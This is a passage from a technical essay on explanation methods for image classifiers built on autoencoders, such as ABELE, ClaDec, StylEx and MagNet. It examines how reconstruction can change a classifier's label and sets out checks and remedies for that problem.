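6. Generate new codes that satisfy the rule and decode them into exemplars, which should share the original's label. Codes that satisfy the counterfactual rules become counter-exemplars.
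7. Subtract every exemplar from the original and take the median difference at each pixel. This is the heat map.

Yellow on the map marks areas that the original and the exemplars share, which should stay unchanged to keep the same label. Blue marks what only the original has, and red marks what only the exemplars have. Guidotti and colleagues interpret the blue and red areas as ones that can change without affecting the label.

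In one of their examples, a generated 9 became a 4 when its loop had a hole at the top, and a 7 when the lower part of the loop was too thin. This is informative about how the classifier behaves on generated digits. It also suggests that the lower edge, which the flattened 9 loses in reconstruction, can decide the label.

The autoencoder in this experiment compressed each digit into four numbers and was trained on 8,000 images. On new digits, its root-mean-square error was 43.6, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. That is equivalent to erasing about 23 fully inked pixels per digit, and erasing eight may be enough to remove the edge of a small loop. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the error was 20.3 for training images but 45.1 for new images, which are the ones users want explained. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin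 Lesion Labeling* (2023) has since applied ABELE to medical images of skin lesions.

### Rules for the wrong region

The tree learns only from decoded images, so the label it gives to z approximates the classifier's label for the reconstruction. If the flattened 9 is encoded among the sevens, the rule will probably assign the label 7. The exemplars are then sevens, and any nines appear as counter-exemplars.

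The mistake makes the heat map misleading. The original has ink on the lower edge of the loop and the sevens don't, so the map colours the edge blue. A user would conclude that the edge can be removed without changing the label, but removing it turns the 9 into a 7.

This can happen even when the tree matches the classifier perfectly on the generated neighbours. Suppose ABELE used the β = 2 decoder from the two-coordinate example. Every decoded point would have x₂ = 0 and a score of −0.5x₁, so a tree that only tests whether the decoded x₁ is below −1 would always agree with the classifier on these points. For A, whose reconstruction is (0.75, 0), the tree would give a negative label and a rule that doesn't mention x₂. The map would show x₂ as free to vary, but lowering A's x₂ from 1.6 to 1 would change the classifier's label to negative.

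Blue areas can be wrong even when the reconstruction doesn't change the label. If the decoder can't draw a hospital's marker on an X-ray, no exemplar contains the marker, and the map shows it as free to vary even if the classifier relies on it. Latentshift-max would leave the marker blank, which at least doesn't imply that the label would stay the same if the marker were removed.

The original paper describes no check that would catch such an error. The discriminator tests whether a code is plausible, and the code of an ordinary 7 passes as easily as that of a 9. Looking for neighbours with the original image's label makes the tree more likely to learn where the nearest 9s are, but it doesn't make z one of them.

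Guidotti and colleagues also measure fidelity, the share of neighbours on which the tree agrees with the classifier. They compare ABELE's fidelity with that of LIME, a widely used method that obscures parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. ABELE had higher fidelity for random forests, classifiers made of many decision trees, and LIME had slightly higher fidelity for neural networks. Because ABELE's fidelity counts only decoded neighbours, it can be 100% even when the tree gives the wrong label for the original.

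In a separate test that did use the originals, the researchers painted over pixels with low values in the heat map and counted how often the classifier kept its label. ABELE was among the best methods on MNIST with white or grey paint, but did poorly with black, which erases ink. The map's formula gives a value near zero to ink that the original shares with its exemplars, and a high positive value to ink found only in the original. The test therefore erases the shared ink first, and can't show whether the blue strokes were free to vary.

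ABELE's maps also changed little when the researchers added specks of noise to an image without changing its label. On MNIST with a neural network, ABELE's average sensitivity was 0.38 and LIME's was 1.49. The researchers attribute this stability to the autoencoder, which can also remove noise from images. Stability is desirable if the classifier also ignores the specks. But an autoencoder that removes specks may also remove a short stroke that the classifier uses, and the explanation would then be stable because it leaves out part of the evidence.

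### Stricter checks on the neighbours

Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* that we can't assume ABELE's tree has perfect fidelity. Their successor method, POEM, saves time by calculating explanations in advance and reusing them for new images. It reuses a stored explanation only if the classifier gives the new image and the stored one the same label, the new image's code lies inside the stored neighbourhood, and both codes follow the same branch of the tree. POEM also runs the classifier on each candidate picture, keeping an exemplar only if its label matches the original's and a counter-exemplar only if its label differs.

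The check on exemplars is an improvement because it would discard the sevens offered as exemplars of the flattened 9. But none of the conditions compares the original's label with the reconstruction's. If the stored image is another flattened 9 that is also reconstructed as a 7, POEM could reuse the rule, because the classifier labels both originals 9 and both codes can follow a branch that ends in 7. It would then discard most of the candidates and might find few exemplars.

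The counter-exemplars are less well protected from changes introduced by decoding. POEM moves the code across one of the tree's thresholds and accepts the first plausible picture with a label other than 9. It can accept a picture labeled 7 even if decoding caused most of the change from 9 to 7. The same thing happens when a counterfactual search stops at the reconstruction.

In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) argue that a generator has to reconstruct the input well to find its neighbourhood "rather than some others". They also require similar texts to have similar codes, so that a small step from the input's code gives a related sentence. They avoid variational autoencoders because the KL penalty reduces reconstruction accuracy, and instead use an adversarial autoencoder trained to restore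 damaged sentences. Their method, XPROA, fits a linear model to the classifier's labels for generated texts, giving more weight to texts that resemble the original. This weighting reduces the influence of distant texts but can't make up for a lack of close ones.

The neighbours can strongly affect an explanation. For the restaurant review "the dessert is very bland", XPROA correctly identified "bland" as the decisive word, but also listed "sausage" as important, although it isn't in the review. The word came from a generated neighbouring sentence that the classifier had wrongly labelled negative. XPROA lists such words separately from those in the review, so a reader can tell where they came from, whereas a heat map drawn over the original has no separate place for features of the neighbours.

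Cai and colleagues found that the quality of the explanations depended heavily on the generator. They also built a version that edits the words of real reviews directly, without an autoencoder. It was competitive with XPROA, though its sentences were sometimes ungrammatical.

### Switches that add or remove strokes

Decision rules about codes are hard to read because a number in a code may not correspond to anything a person would name. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues (2021) aim for explanations of the more natural form "an input belongs to a class because it has A and B and does not have C." The method has to discover the concepts A, B and C without labels.

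The method trains a variational autoencoder whose code includes binary variables. Training encourages the model to reproduce the data distribution and certain binary variables to have a large causal influence on the classifier's output. Users can add prior knowledge to make the concepts easier to interpret.

On handwritten letters, the switches add or remove strokes. The method tests a switch by flipping it, decoding the new code and running the classifier on the resulting letter. The results form a graph of which switches turn one letter into another. For example, if a switch controls the bottom stroke, turning it off can change an E into an F, so an explanation of the E would include the bottom stroke.

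Flipping a switch is an experiment on the classifier, so it gives better evidence than a correlation between strokes and labels. But the experiment compares two decoded letters, and Tran and colleagues also group their samples by the classifier's label for the reconstruction, not for the original. This makes the graph consistent, since both letters in every comparison come from the decoder, but it puts an original whose label changes in reconstruction into another letter's group.

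Suppose someone writes an E with a very short bottom stroke, and the classifier labels it E. If the autoencoder leaves the stroke out, the classifier may label the reconstruction F. The explanation would then be that the letter is an F because it has top and middle strokes but no bottom stroke, even though the user can see a bottom stroke in the original. Unless another part of the code records the stroke's length, a switch may cause this error more readily than a continuous number would, because it has no setting for half a stroke.

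Tran and colleagues report no letter that changed class through reconstruction alone in their main results or appendices. The example is therefore an inference from how the method works. Their pictures of letters before and after a switch start from reconstructions, which makes such a case hard to spot. They warn in an appendix about a different problem, inconsistent and cherry-picked concepts.

Training for causal influence may reduce the risk for common strokes. Pixel error alone gives little weight to a short stroke, but with this training the model can assign a switch to one that changes the labels of many letters. A stroke that determines the label of only a few unusual letters adds little to the average influence, so training still does little to preserve it.

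## Detecting a changed label before trusting an explanation

All of these methods can produce an unedited reconstruction with very little computation. A program can therefore check whether the label has changed before deciding whether the explanation is worth computing.

### Running the classifier twice

The test that takes the least compute is to classify the original input, encode and decode it without an edit, and classify the result. If the two classes differ, an explanation built on the reconstruction describes a different decision from the one the classifier made about the original.

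Even if the reconstruction keeps the original's class, a drop in score still matters when it removes most of the original's margin over the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.56 to 0.51 removes five-sixths of that margin.

With more than two classes, the rest of the output can change even when the top class and its score don't. Suppose the classifier gives an original 0.60 for 9, 0.30 for 4 and 0.10 for 7, but gives the reconstruction 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The label is still 9, but the nearest alternative is now 7 instead of 4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence expresses such differences as one number. For two outputs P and Q with average M, it is

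JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

It is 0 for identical outputs and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. In this example it is 0.05.

Softmax can hide a large change when the classifier is very confident. Suppose a two-class network's raw score for the top class, before softmax, leads the other by 10 for the original and by 6 for the reconstruction. The top-class probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.998, which look almost the same although the lead has shrunk by 40%. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 10 before softmax gives 0.73 and 0.65, which makes the change easier to see. Comparing the raw scores directly also works.

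The test should use the same settings as the explanation method, including resizing and sampling noise. If the method resizes images, classifying the resized original as well helps show whether resizing or the autoencoder changed the label.

### A procedure for a held-out set

Every input that gets an explanation needs this test. A held-out set also shows how often the method fails before anyone relies on it:

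1. Collect images that neither the classifier nor the autoencoder saw in training, because an autoencoder can do much worse on new images, as ABELE's did.
2. Prepare each image as the explanation method would, and classify it.
3. Reconstruct it without an edit, and classify the reconstruction.
4. Record both classes, the score gap and the divergence.
5. Count the label changes in a table with the original's class in the rows and the reconstruction's class in the columns.
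6. Repeat the count separately for typical and unusual images.

The table by class matters because the overall rate could be 2% when a fifth of all nines change label and no other digit does. For the last step, researchers shouldn't use the same autoencoder to measure how unusual each image is, because it may reconstruct some unusual images very well. They could use stroke thickness, scanner model or a person's judgement instead, as long as they define the groups before they see the results.

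If a test finds no changed labels in 200 independent images, the true rate of change could still be about 1.5% at 95% confidence. For a true rate p, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 1.49%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of images. If only 20 of the 200 images are unusual, finding no changes among them allows a rate of up to 14% for that group. These limits assume that the images are independent. Two hundred slices from ten patients may provide little more information than ten independent cases, and finding no changes in ten cases allows a rate of up to 26%.

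The result applies only to the classifier and autoencoder tested together. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, passed attacked CIFAR-10 photographs through autoencoders trained on pixel error, with a code of 40 numbers. A simple classifier was right on 80% of clean originals and about 60% of these reconstructions. A stronger one was right on 93% of clean originals but only about 16% of the reconstructions. The figures hardly varied with the type of attack, so reconstruction probably caused most of the loss. A more accurate classifier can therefore be much more sensitive to reconstruction.

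### When the outputs agree

The label and even the score can stay the same while the reasons for them change. In the two-coordinate example, the point (−4, −0.5) scores 1.5, and its reconstruction at β = 1, (−3.5, −0.25), also scores 1.5. But the contribution of x₁ falls from +2.0 to +1.75, and that of x₂ shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25. The autoencoder removed half of the evidence against the positive label and an equal amount of the evidence for it, so the score did not change.

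In an extreme case, Vacanti and Van Looveren trained another autoencoder only to make the classifier's output for the reconstruction match its output for the original, with no penalty for pixel error. One of its reconstructions of an attacked photograph looks like noise at first glance, but the classifier gives it the correct class. Matching outputs are therefore no evidence that two pictures show the same thing.

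The classifier and the autoencoder can also make the same mistake. If the classifier mislabels the flattened 9 as a 7 and the autoencoder rebuilds it as a 7, the outputs agree. The user then sees a convincing 7 and has less reason to suspect an error. This is a real risk when both networks learned from the same data and that data contained few nines of that shape.

Comparing the classifier's internal features, the intermediate values it computes before its output, can reveal a change in the reasons for its label. In the earlier example, the unit that stays at zero until x₂ exceeds 1 has a value of 0.6 for A and 0 for A's reconstruction. This difference would be visible even if other units made up for the loss in the final score. Vacanti and Van Looveren use a small extra layer to convert a hidden layer's values into a probability distribution, then compare the distributions for the original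 and the reconstruction. They use this comparison in training, where it raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by one to two percentage points, but it could also serve as a test.

Deciding how large a difference must be to matter is difficult because some features barely affect the label. One option is to weight each feature's change by its effect on the score. Another is to compare the differences with those between ordinary images of the same class.

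With a variational autoencoder, the program can also draw many codes from the encoder's distribution, decode each one and count how often the classifier assigns the original label. At β = 1 in the two-coordinate example, 65% of B's sampled reconstructions keep its positive label. The other 35% change class, even though the noise-free reconstruction doesn't. This matters for any explanation method that samples its codes.

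Sampling can't detect a loss that all the samples share. At β = 2, the decoder always returns 0 for x₂, and 98% of A's samples get the same wrong label, negative. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, found something similar in trained networks. They changed images slightly so that a variational autoencoder or VAE-GAN would rebuild them as a different class. Sampling the code instead of using its mean made little visible difference to most reconstructions, and the attacks generally still worked.

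Only human labelling can detect true-label changes directly. Each person should see originals and reconstructions in a mixed order, never both versions of the same image, and should be able to answer "can't tell". To save work, people can label every case where the predicted label changed and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 40 of 1,000 predicted labels changed, and people label those 40 plus 200 of the other 960. If they find 2 true-label changes among the 200, there are probably about 10 among the 960, and comparing predicted labels would have missed all of them.

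### Pixel error and unusualness as warning signs

Rejecting reconstructions with a large pixel error, or inputs that look unusual, is not a reliable way to detect a changed label, as two points from the running example show. The point (0, 0.6) scores 0.6 and is positive, but its reconstruction at β = 1, (0, 0.3), is negative. Its squared error is only 0.09, and its squared distance from the mean, adjusted for spread, is 0.36. The point (−4, −0.9) has a squared error of 0.45 and a squared distance of 4.81, but it keeps its label. Any cutoff on either measure that rejects the first point also rejects the second.

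A small error guarantees the label only if the classifier's sensitivity is known. If the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

|f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ K ‖x − x̂‖

For the linear classifier, K is √1.25, or about 1.12. The point (0, 0.6) scores 0.1 above the threshold, so its label would be guaranteed to stay the same if the reconstruction lay within about 0.09 of it. The reconstruction is 0.3 away, so the guarantee doesn't apply. For deep networks, K can be so large that the guarantee is useless, as adversarial examples show.

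Unusualness scores also have problems. Osada and colleagues explain that generative models often assign a higher likelihood to images of an unfamiliar kind than to images like those in their training data. Another method checks whether the code's distance from the centre is close to √d, where most codes in d dimensions lie. The same researchers point out that the five-number code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) passes this check although its first value is improbable. With a hundred numbers, a code with one value of 10 and 99 zeros also passes, although that value is ten standard deviations from the mean.

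Scores of how unusual an image is, along with pixel error, are useful for deciding which images people should label first. But even a perfect unusualness score wouldn't show whether reconstruction preserved the evidence the classifier uses.

### The same comparison as a defence against attacks

Researchers first compared a classifier's outputs for an input and its autoencoder reconstruction to detect adversarial examples. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) protected a classifier with autoencoders trained only on ordinary images. One kind of detector rejected inputs that differed greatly from their reconstructions in pixel values, but it was less effective on attacked images when this difference was small. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier's outputs for such an image and its reconstruction could still differ a lot, so they added detectors that measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between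 the two outputs. If no detector rejected an input, MagNet classified its reconstruction instead of the original.

This design assumes that ordinary images keep their class, which is usually but not always true. Without MagNet, the CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 90.6% of ordinary test images. On reconstructions from eight autoencoders, it was right on 88.7% to 89.3%. Meng and Chen reasonably consider this a small drop in accuracy for a defence, but it means that at least 1.3% to 1.9% of the labels changed, and probably more, because corrected mistakes offset some of the new ones.

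Carlini and Wagner found in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) that attackers who prepare for MagNet can defeat it in at least 99% of cases, with only slightly larger changes to the image. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes a weakness even against attackers who don't know about MagNet, if they limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes instead of the sum of their squares.

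Other detectors kept the basic idea. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) measures both pixel error and the difference between outputs for each image, and rejects images whose pair of values is an outlier. Using both makes sense because either can be small when the other is large.

Vacanti and Van Looveren used the output-matching autoencoder described above. On MNIST, its divergence score separated attacked from ordinary images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999 for two strong attacks. The score also responded to damage that wasn't designed to fool the classifier. They tested photographs altered by noise, blur or changes in brightness. When the damage made the classifier mislabel an image, the score averaged about three to six times as high as when the label stayed the same.

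When a classifier labels an input and its reconstruction differently, someone defending the classifier against attack suspects the input, so it makes sense to reject it or use the reconstruction's label. Someone explaining the classifier's decision suspects the reconstruction instead.

Explanations also need a different threshold. Meng and Chen set theirs so that each divergence detector would reject no more than 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A threshold chosen this way would accept at least 99% of ordinary images, however poorly the autoencoder reconstructed them. A better threshold would be based on the largest score gap acceptable for the explanation.

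Carlini and Wagner's result is less of a problem here, because reconstruction error isn't designed to escape detection. It would be a bigger problem if someone who supplied the input wanted to mislead the person reading the explanation.

### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

A program that compares outputs can tell that something changed, but a person looking at a distorted picture may also want to know whether the classifier or the decoder is responsible. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, address this with a method called ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder. It explains a decision by turning the classifier's internal values into a picture:

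1. Run the original through the trained classifier and record its activations, the values that one chosen layer computes.
2. Train a decoder to rebuild the original from these activations, without changing the classifier. The basic version minimises squared pixel error, and an optional version adds a classification loss.
3. Train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder and decoder learn together and only to reconstruct.
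4. Show the original, ClaDec's picture and the reference's picture side by side.

Schneider and Vlachos attribute the loss of a detail to decoding if it is missing from both the reference picture and ClaDec's, and to the classifier if it is missing only from ClaDec's. In one example from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, neither picture of a handbag showed detailed texture, but only the reference kept the grey tones. They conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on grey tones.

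ClaDec can help explain a mistake because, unlike a search through an autoencoder's code, it starts from the classifier's own response to the original. In one example, the classifier labelled a handwritten 9 as a 7. The picture from the third-to-last layer still resembled a 9 with a slightly open loop. The opening was wider in the next layer's picture, and the last layer's picture was a 7. However, this 9 was the only digit in the example that the reference visibly distorted at the last layer, so decoding may have contributed to the change.

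To measure fidelity, Schneider and Vlachos trained one new classifier on ClaDec's pictures and another on the reference's. They reasoned that pictures that capture what a good classifier uses should be easier to classify. They tested five layers of two types of network, VGG and ResNet, on three image collections. These are some of the accuracies:

| Network and images | Layer | ClaDec's pictures | Reference's pictures |
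|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | Last | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | Last | 31% | 37% |
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | Second-to-last | 41% | 37% |
| ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | Last | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet, MNIST | Last | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Last | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Second-to-last | 60.2% | 53.2% |

ClaDec had higher accuracy in 23 of the 30 comparisons, although its pictures had larger pixel error in 29. This is further evidence that pixel error is a poor guide to class information. But ClaDec did worse in four of the six last-layer comparisons, by about 12 percentage points for ResNet on CIFAR-100. This is a serious weakness because the last layer is closest to the decision. Schneider and Vlachos point out that this layer has few values, and often only a few are active.

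These figures, like the results of Dombrowski and colleagues, come from newly trained classifiers, so they are weak evidence of whether the classifier being explained would keep its labels.

### Can the differences be attributed to the classifier?

Schneider and Vlachos argue that a difference between the original and ClaDec's picture can be attributed to the classifier if the reference's picture lacks that difference. They support this with a linear example in which the classifier uses one direction of variation and the reference keeps another. The rule works in that example, but it can fail when a classifier combines several features.

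Suppose the only activation in the two-coordinate example is the score, s = x₂ − 0.5x₁. The decoder that minimises squared error returns the average point with that score, (−s, 0.5s). The point A = (1, 1.6) scores 1.1, so ClaDec reconstructs it as (−1.1, 0.55). A reference with a one-number code reconstructs A as (1, 0).

The reference preserves x₁ and ClaDec reverses its sign, so the rule wrongly implies that the classifier discards x₁, which accounts for half the variance of the score. The activation records only the total evidence, and the decoder fills in the most typical parts for that total. Running the classifier on the picture wouldn't reveal the problem, because (−1.1, 0.55) also scores exactly 1.1.

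One of the CIFAR-100 examples may show the same effect. From the last layer's activations for an image of a Black girl, whom the classifier had misclassified, the decoder reconstructed a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos interpret the change as information about the classifier. But if the activations don't specify a person's appearance, the decoder tends to draw whatever was most common in its training data.

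Training the two decoders separately also introduces differences, because they start from different random weights and receive different codes. Even two reference autoencoders trained in the same way would probably differ in some details. Researchers could train several of each kind and count only differences larger than those between the references.

However, repetition wouldn't remove a systematic disadvantage for ClaDec. The reference's encoder learns to store information in a form its decoder can use, while ClaDec's decoder has to work with activations learned for classification. Those activations may contain details that the classifier's later layers use but the decoder can't reconstruct.

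As a control, Schneider and Vlachos applied ClaDec to a classifier with random weights, which hadn't learned to rely on anything. The pixel error of its pictures still exceeded the reference's by 2.11 units, compared with 2.74 for the trained classifier. So roughly three-quarters of the usual gap can appear without any learned preference for some details over others. Training did make the pictures more informative, since new classifiers reached 89.5% accuracy on the trained classifier's pictures and 85.0% on the untrained one's.

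If the references consistently reproduce a detail and ClaDec's decoders don't, the comparison shows only that the detail is hard to recover from that layer. To test whether the classifier uses the detail, researchers can change it in the original and run the classifier again.

Schneider and Vlachos did a version of this test. They covered one of 16 possible squares in each original and measured how much ClaDec's picture changed there. For the last layer of VGG on MNIST, covering the square with the largest change reduced the classifier's accuracy to 77.2%, while covering the one with the smallest change left it at 99.3%. This is good evidence that ClaDec's pictures respond to areas the classifier uses. The method was less reliable at earlier layers, where the largest change was sometimes in empty background.

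### What people noticed in ClaDec's pictures

Schneider and Vlachos also asked 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning, to compare originals with ClaDec's pictures. The study used 100 Fashion-MNIST images and the second-to-last layer of a VGG network. Each participant described five pairs in their own words, and the researchers judged 98% of the 295 responses to be valid. People most often mentioned the overall shape (66% of responses), a specific feature (40%), colour or grey tone (29%), and pattern or texture (24%).

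In about 2% of responses, participants said that the reconstructions tended to look like another class. One wrote that the picture had lost its patterns and zipper and was "no longer a sweater but a shirt". In about 1% of responses, participants could recognise the object in ClaDec's picture but not in the original. These participants were directly describing how common features replaced unusual ones, as happens with the flattened 9.

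The 2% isn't a rate of true-label changes. Nobody asked the participants to name the class, and they saw both pictures together, so some may have noticed a change of class without mentioning it. Most pairs received three responses, so the six or so reports could concern six of the 100 pairs or only two. The participants also didn't see the reference's picture, because the researchers wanted to keep the task simple and the reference looked much like the original for these images. We can't tell from their answers whether the classifier or the decoder removed the zipper.

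## Ways to keep the classifier's decision intact

Running the classifier on both the original and the reconstruction shows whether the label changed. Fixing a changed label requires changing the decoder, the code, the image that the search scores, or the classifier itself.

### Training the decoder to preserve the output

Ordinary autoencoder training never uses the classifier, so an obvious remedy is to add a classifier-consistency loss. This is a penalty for any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the reconstruction. StylEx, the method described in *Explaining in Style* (2021), does this with the image generator StyleGAN2 and an encoder, which learn together as an autoencoder while the classifier stays fixed. Their training loss already covers pixel differences, perceptual differences and realism. The consistency term is

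KL(C(x̂) ‖ C(x))

where C(x) is the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives to x. The generator also receives C(x) as an input alongside the code.

After training, a program changes the generator's internal settings one at a time and looks for those that affect the classifier's output most. The researchers measured how many of 1,000 images changed class when the program altered up to ten of these settings. They compared StylEx with a version trained without the consistency loss and without C(x) as an input:

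| Classifier | Without both | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinas with or without macular oedema (a swelling) | 0.0% | 100% |

Giving the generator information from the classifier hardly helped with faces, probably because signs of age and gender take up much of a face and a generator reproduces them anyway. It helped a lot with leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Without this information, the generator produced only retinas that the classifier labelled healthy, so presumably every retina with the disease changed class in reconstruction.

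This is good evidence that involving the classifier in training can matter a great deal. However, the comparison removed the loss and the extra input together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also measured whether edits change the label, and the paper doesn't report how often the classifier gives an original and its unedited reconstruction the same label.

The consistency loss doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction keeps its original label. If reconstruction lowers a probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes, but the penalty is only 0.0008. A drop from 0.95 to 0.80 keeps the label, yet the penalty is 0.14. The loss keeps outputs close on average, so it is least effective at preserving labels near the decision threshold.

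Rare images still have little influence on training. Suppose reconstruction lowers the classifier's probability for 30 flattened nines from 0.9 to 0.1. Each adds 1.76 to the loss, or 53 in total. If the probability for 6,000 ordinary digits falls from 0.95 to 0.90, each adds only about 0.02, but together they add 124. A model with limited capacity may therefore improve on the ordinary digits first.

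Supplying C(x) creates another risk, that the generator will reproduce the output without the evidence for it. In the two-coordinate example, where the score is x₂ − 0.5x₁, a generator that received the score of A = (1, 1.6) could return (−1.1, 0.55), which has the same score but the wrong sign for x₁. StylEx's pixel and perceptual losses make such substitutions less likely but don't rule them out for small details.

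### Losses that use the true class

ClaDec, which decodes a classifier's internal activations into a picture, has an optional loss that looks similar. Schneider and Vlachos train the decoder to minimise

(1 − α) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + α · loss(C(x̂), y)

where α sets the balance and y is the true class of x. Suppose the classifier labels an oddly written 9 as a 4. A consistency loss favours a reconstruction that the classifier also labels 4, which preserves the mistake so that a user can study it. ClaDec's loss favours one that the classifier labels 9, which hides the mistake.

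The two losses also differ when the classifier is right. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.60 on the original, a reconstruction that raises this to 0.99 lowers the true-class loss from 0.51 to 0.01 but raises the consistency loss from 0 to 0.46. A decoder trained on true classes can therefore make the classifier look more certain than it was on the original.

Schneider and Vlachos varied α for a VGG and a ResNet network and trained new classifiers on the resulting pictures:

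| α | VGG, pixel error | VGG, new classifier's accuracy | ResNet, pixel error | ResNet, new classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% | 12.2 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% | 13.3 | 90.9% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% | 34.5 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% | 416.5 | 91.2% |

At α = 0.9, the extra loss brought most of the gain in accuracy and raised pixel error by only about a tenth. Larger values of α made the pictures much worse and barely improved accuracy further. The paper lists the classification loss at each setting, but the values for intermediate α don't match the totals beside them, so it is safer to rely on the pixel errors.

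The handbag images show a less obvious drawback. The handles had many different shapes when α was near 0 but looked much the same when α was large. The loss made each bag look more like a typical member of its class, which is the distortion a remedy should prevent.

Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018), in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, adapted an existing autoencoder instead of training a new one. They first trained it on about 92 million photographs from Flickr to minimise pixel error. They then froze the encoder and adjusted only the decoder, using gradients from a fixed classifier's prediction error. They repeated this for five classifiers and tested each on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures:

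| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | With the plain autoencoder | With the adjusted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 32.30% | 31.08% | 34.85% |
| AlexNet | 54.96% | 51.89% | 56.13% |
| VGG-16 | 71.35% | 67.59% | 71.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.02% | 71.19% | 74.94% |
| Inception v3 | 77.12% | 74.42% | 76.71% |

The adjustment made up for most or all of the lost accuracy, and four of the five classifiers did better than on the originals. This helps users who want better predictions, but it is a problem for explanation, because accuracy can rise only if some wrong labels become right. AlexNet's gain of 1.17 percentage points means that at least 585 photographs changed from a wrong label to the correct one. For each of these, the explanation would describe a decision that AlexNet didn't make about the original. Palacio and colleagues didn't report how many labels changed in total.

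The frozen encoder limits this remedy. The adjusted decoder had no more information about a photograph than the plain one, so it could only make better use of what the code contained or fill in typical details. This autoencoder passed on a lot of information, including the positions of the encoder's strongest responses. A variational autoencoder with a code of twenty numbers would give the decoder much less information.

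Cohen and colleagues point out that an ordinary autoencoder, kept fixed, lets researchers compare several classifiers on the same pictures. Training a separate decoder for each classifier loses this advantage, because a difference between two explanations could then come from the classifiers or from the decoders.

### Signals that people can't see

A decoder might satisfy a consistency loss by adding a faint pattern that the classifier responds to, without restoring the missing feature. The earlier calculation for a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05 shows how faint the pattern could be. Suppose a reconstruction flattens the loop of a 9, which lowers the weighted sum by 1.96. Shifting every pixel by 0.05 in the right direction restores the sum and adds only about 1.96 to the squared error. The code needs to record only that the label was 9, and the decoder can add the same pattern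 to every such digit. A person would see a 7 while the classifier would output 9, so comparing predicted labels would not reveal the error.

ClaDec with α = 1, where pixel error has no weight, gives the clearest evidence that a reconstruction can preserve the classifier's output without looking like the original. The classification loss fell to about 0.01, yet people couldn't recognise the pictures. The output-matching autoencoder of Vacanti and Van Looveren gave a similar result, with a reconstruction that looked like noise. Anyone can see that something is wrong with these pictures, so they are less dangerous than a convincing picture with a hidden signal would be.

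Palacio and colleagues' pictures come closer to that case, because the photographs remained recognisable. The decoders adjusted for AlexNet and ResNet-50 added a regular checkerboard pattern, AlexNet's pictures turned pinkish, and Inception's lost their blues. To test how specific these changes were, the researchers gave each decoder's pictures to the other classifiers. On pictures adjusted for AlexNet, AlexNet was right 56% of the time, but ResNet-50 only 9% and VGG-16 only 1%. On pictures adjusted for ResNet-50, VGG-16 was right 7% of the time. Inception did much better, with 54% on AlexNet's pictures and 72% on ResNet-50's. The pictures adjusted for VGG-16 had the smallest visible changes, and the other three classifiers were nearly as accurate on them as on the originals.

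The effect depended on the pair of networks, and the same adjustment could be disastrous for one classifier and nearly harmless for another. This suggests that the decoders did more than restore the details that identify the object, since that should have helped the other classifiers too. However, the checkerboard and the tints are visible and may have disturbed the classifiers that failed, so the result doesn't prove that there was a hidden signal.

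In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to rebuild clean images from attacked ones. Like a consistency loss, one of its losses trained it to produce images that a fixed classifier would give the same class it had predicted for the clean originals. A second network classified the type of attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 57.5% with the attacked image alone and 94.2% when it also received the small difference between the attacked and rebuilt images. The two networks were trained together, so the first could learn to put information in that difference that helped the second. The result shows that faint differences can carry information a network can use, but part of that information was already in the attack, and the experiment didn't test whether labels were preserved.

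Together, these experiments make it plausible that a decoder could hide a label in a picture that looks right, but none of them shows this happening. A developer who trains with a consistency loss should therefore use additional tests, since comparing outputs only checks what the training optimised. The developer could give the reconstruction to a classifier that has a different architecture and played no part in training, or blur the reconstruction slightly, which removes a fine pattern but leaves a real stroke. Random noise is a weaker test. In the linear example, noise of 0.1 per pixel typically moves the sum by only about 0.14, too little to cancel a pattern that shifts it by 1.96. People should also label some of the pictures, as they would when checking whether the true label has changed.

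### Keeping more of the original

A longer code lets an autoencoder keep more detail without involving the classifier. When Cohen and colleagues compared code lengths, the long codes had lower reconstruction error, but they produced scattered edits and shifted X-rays that didn't change smoothly from one to the next.

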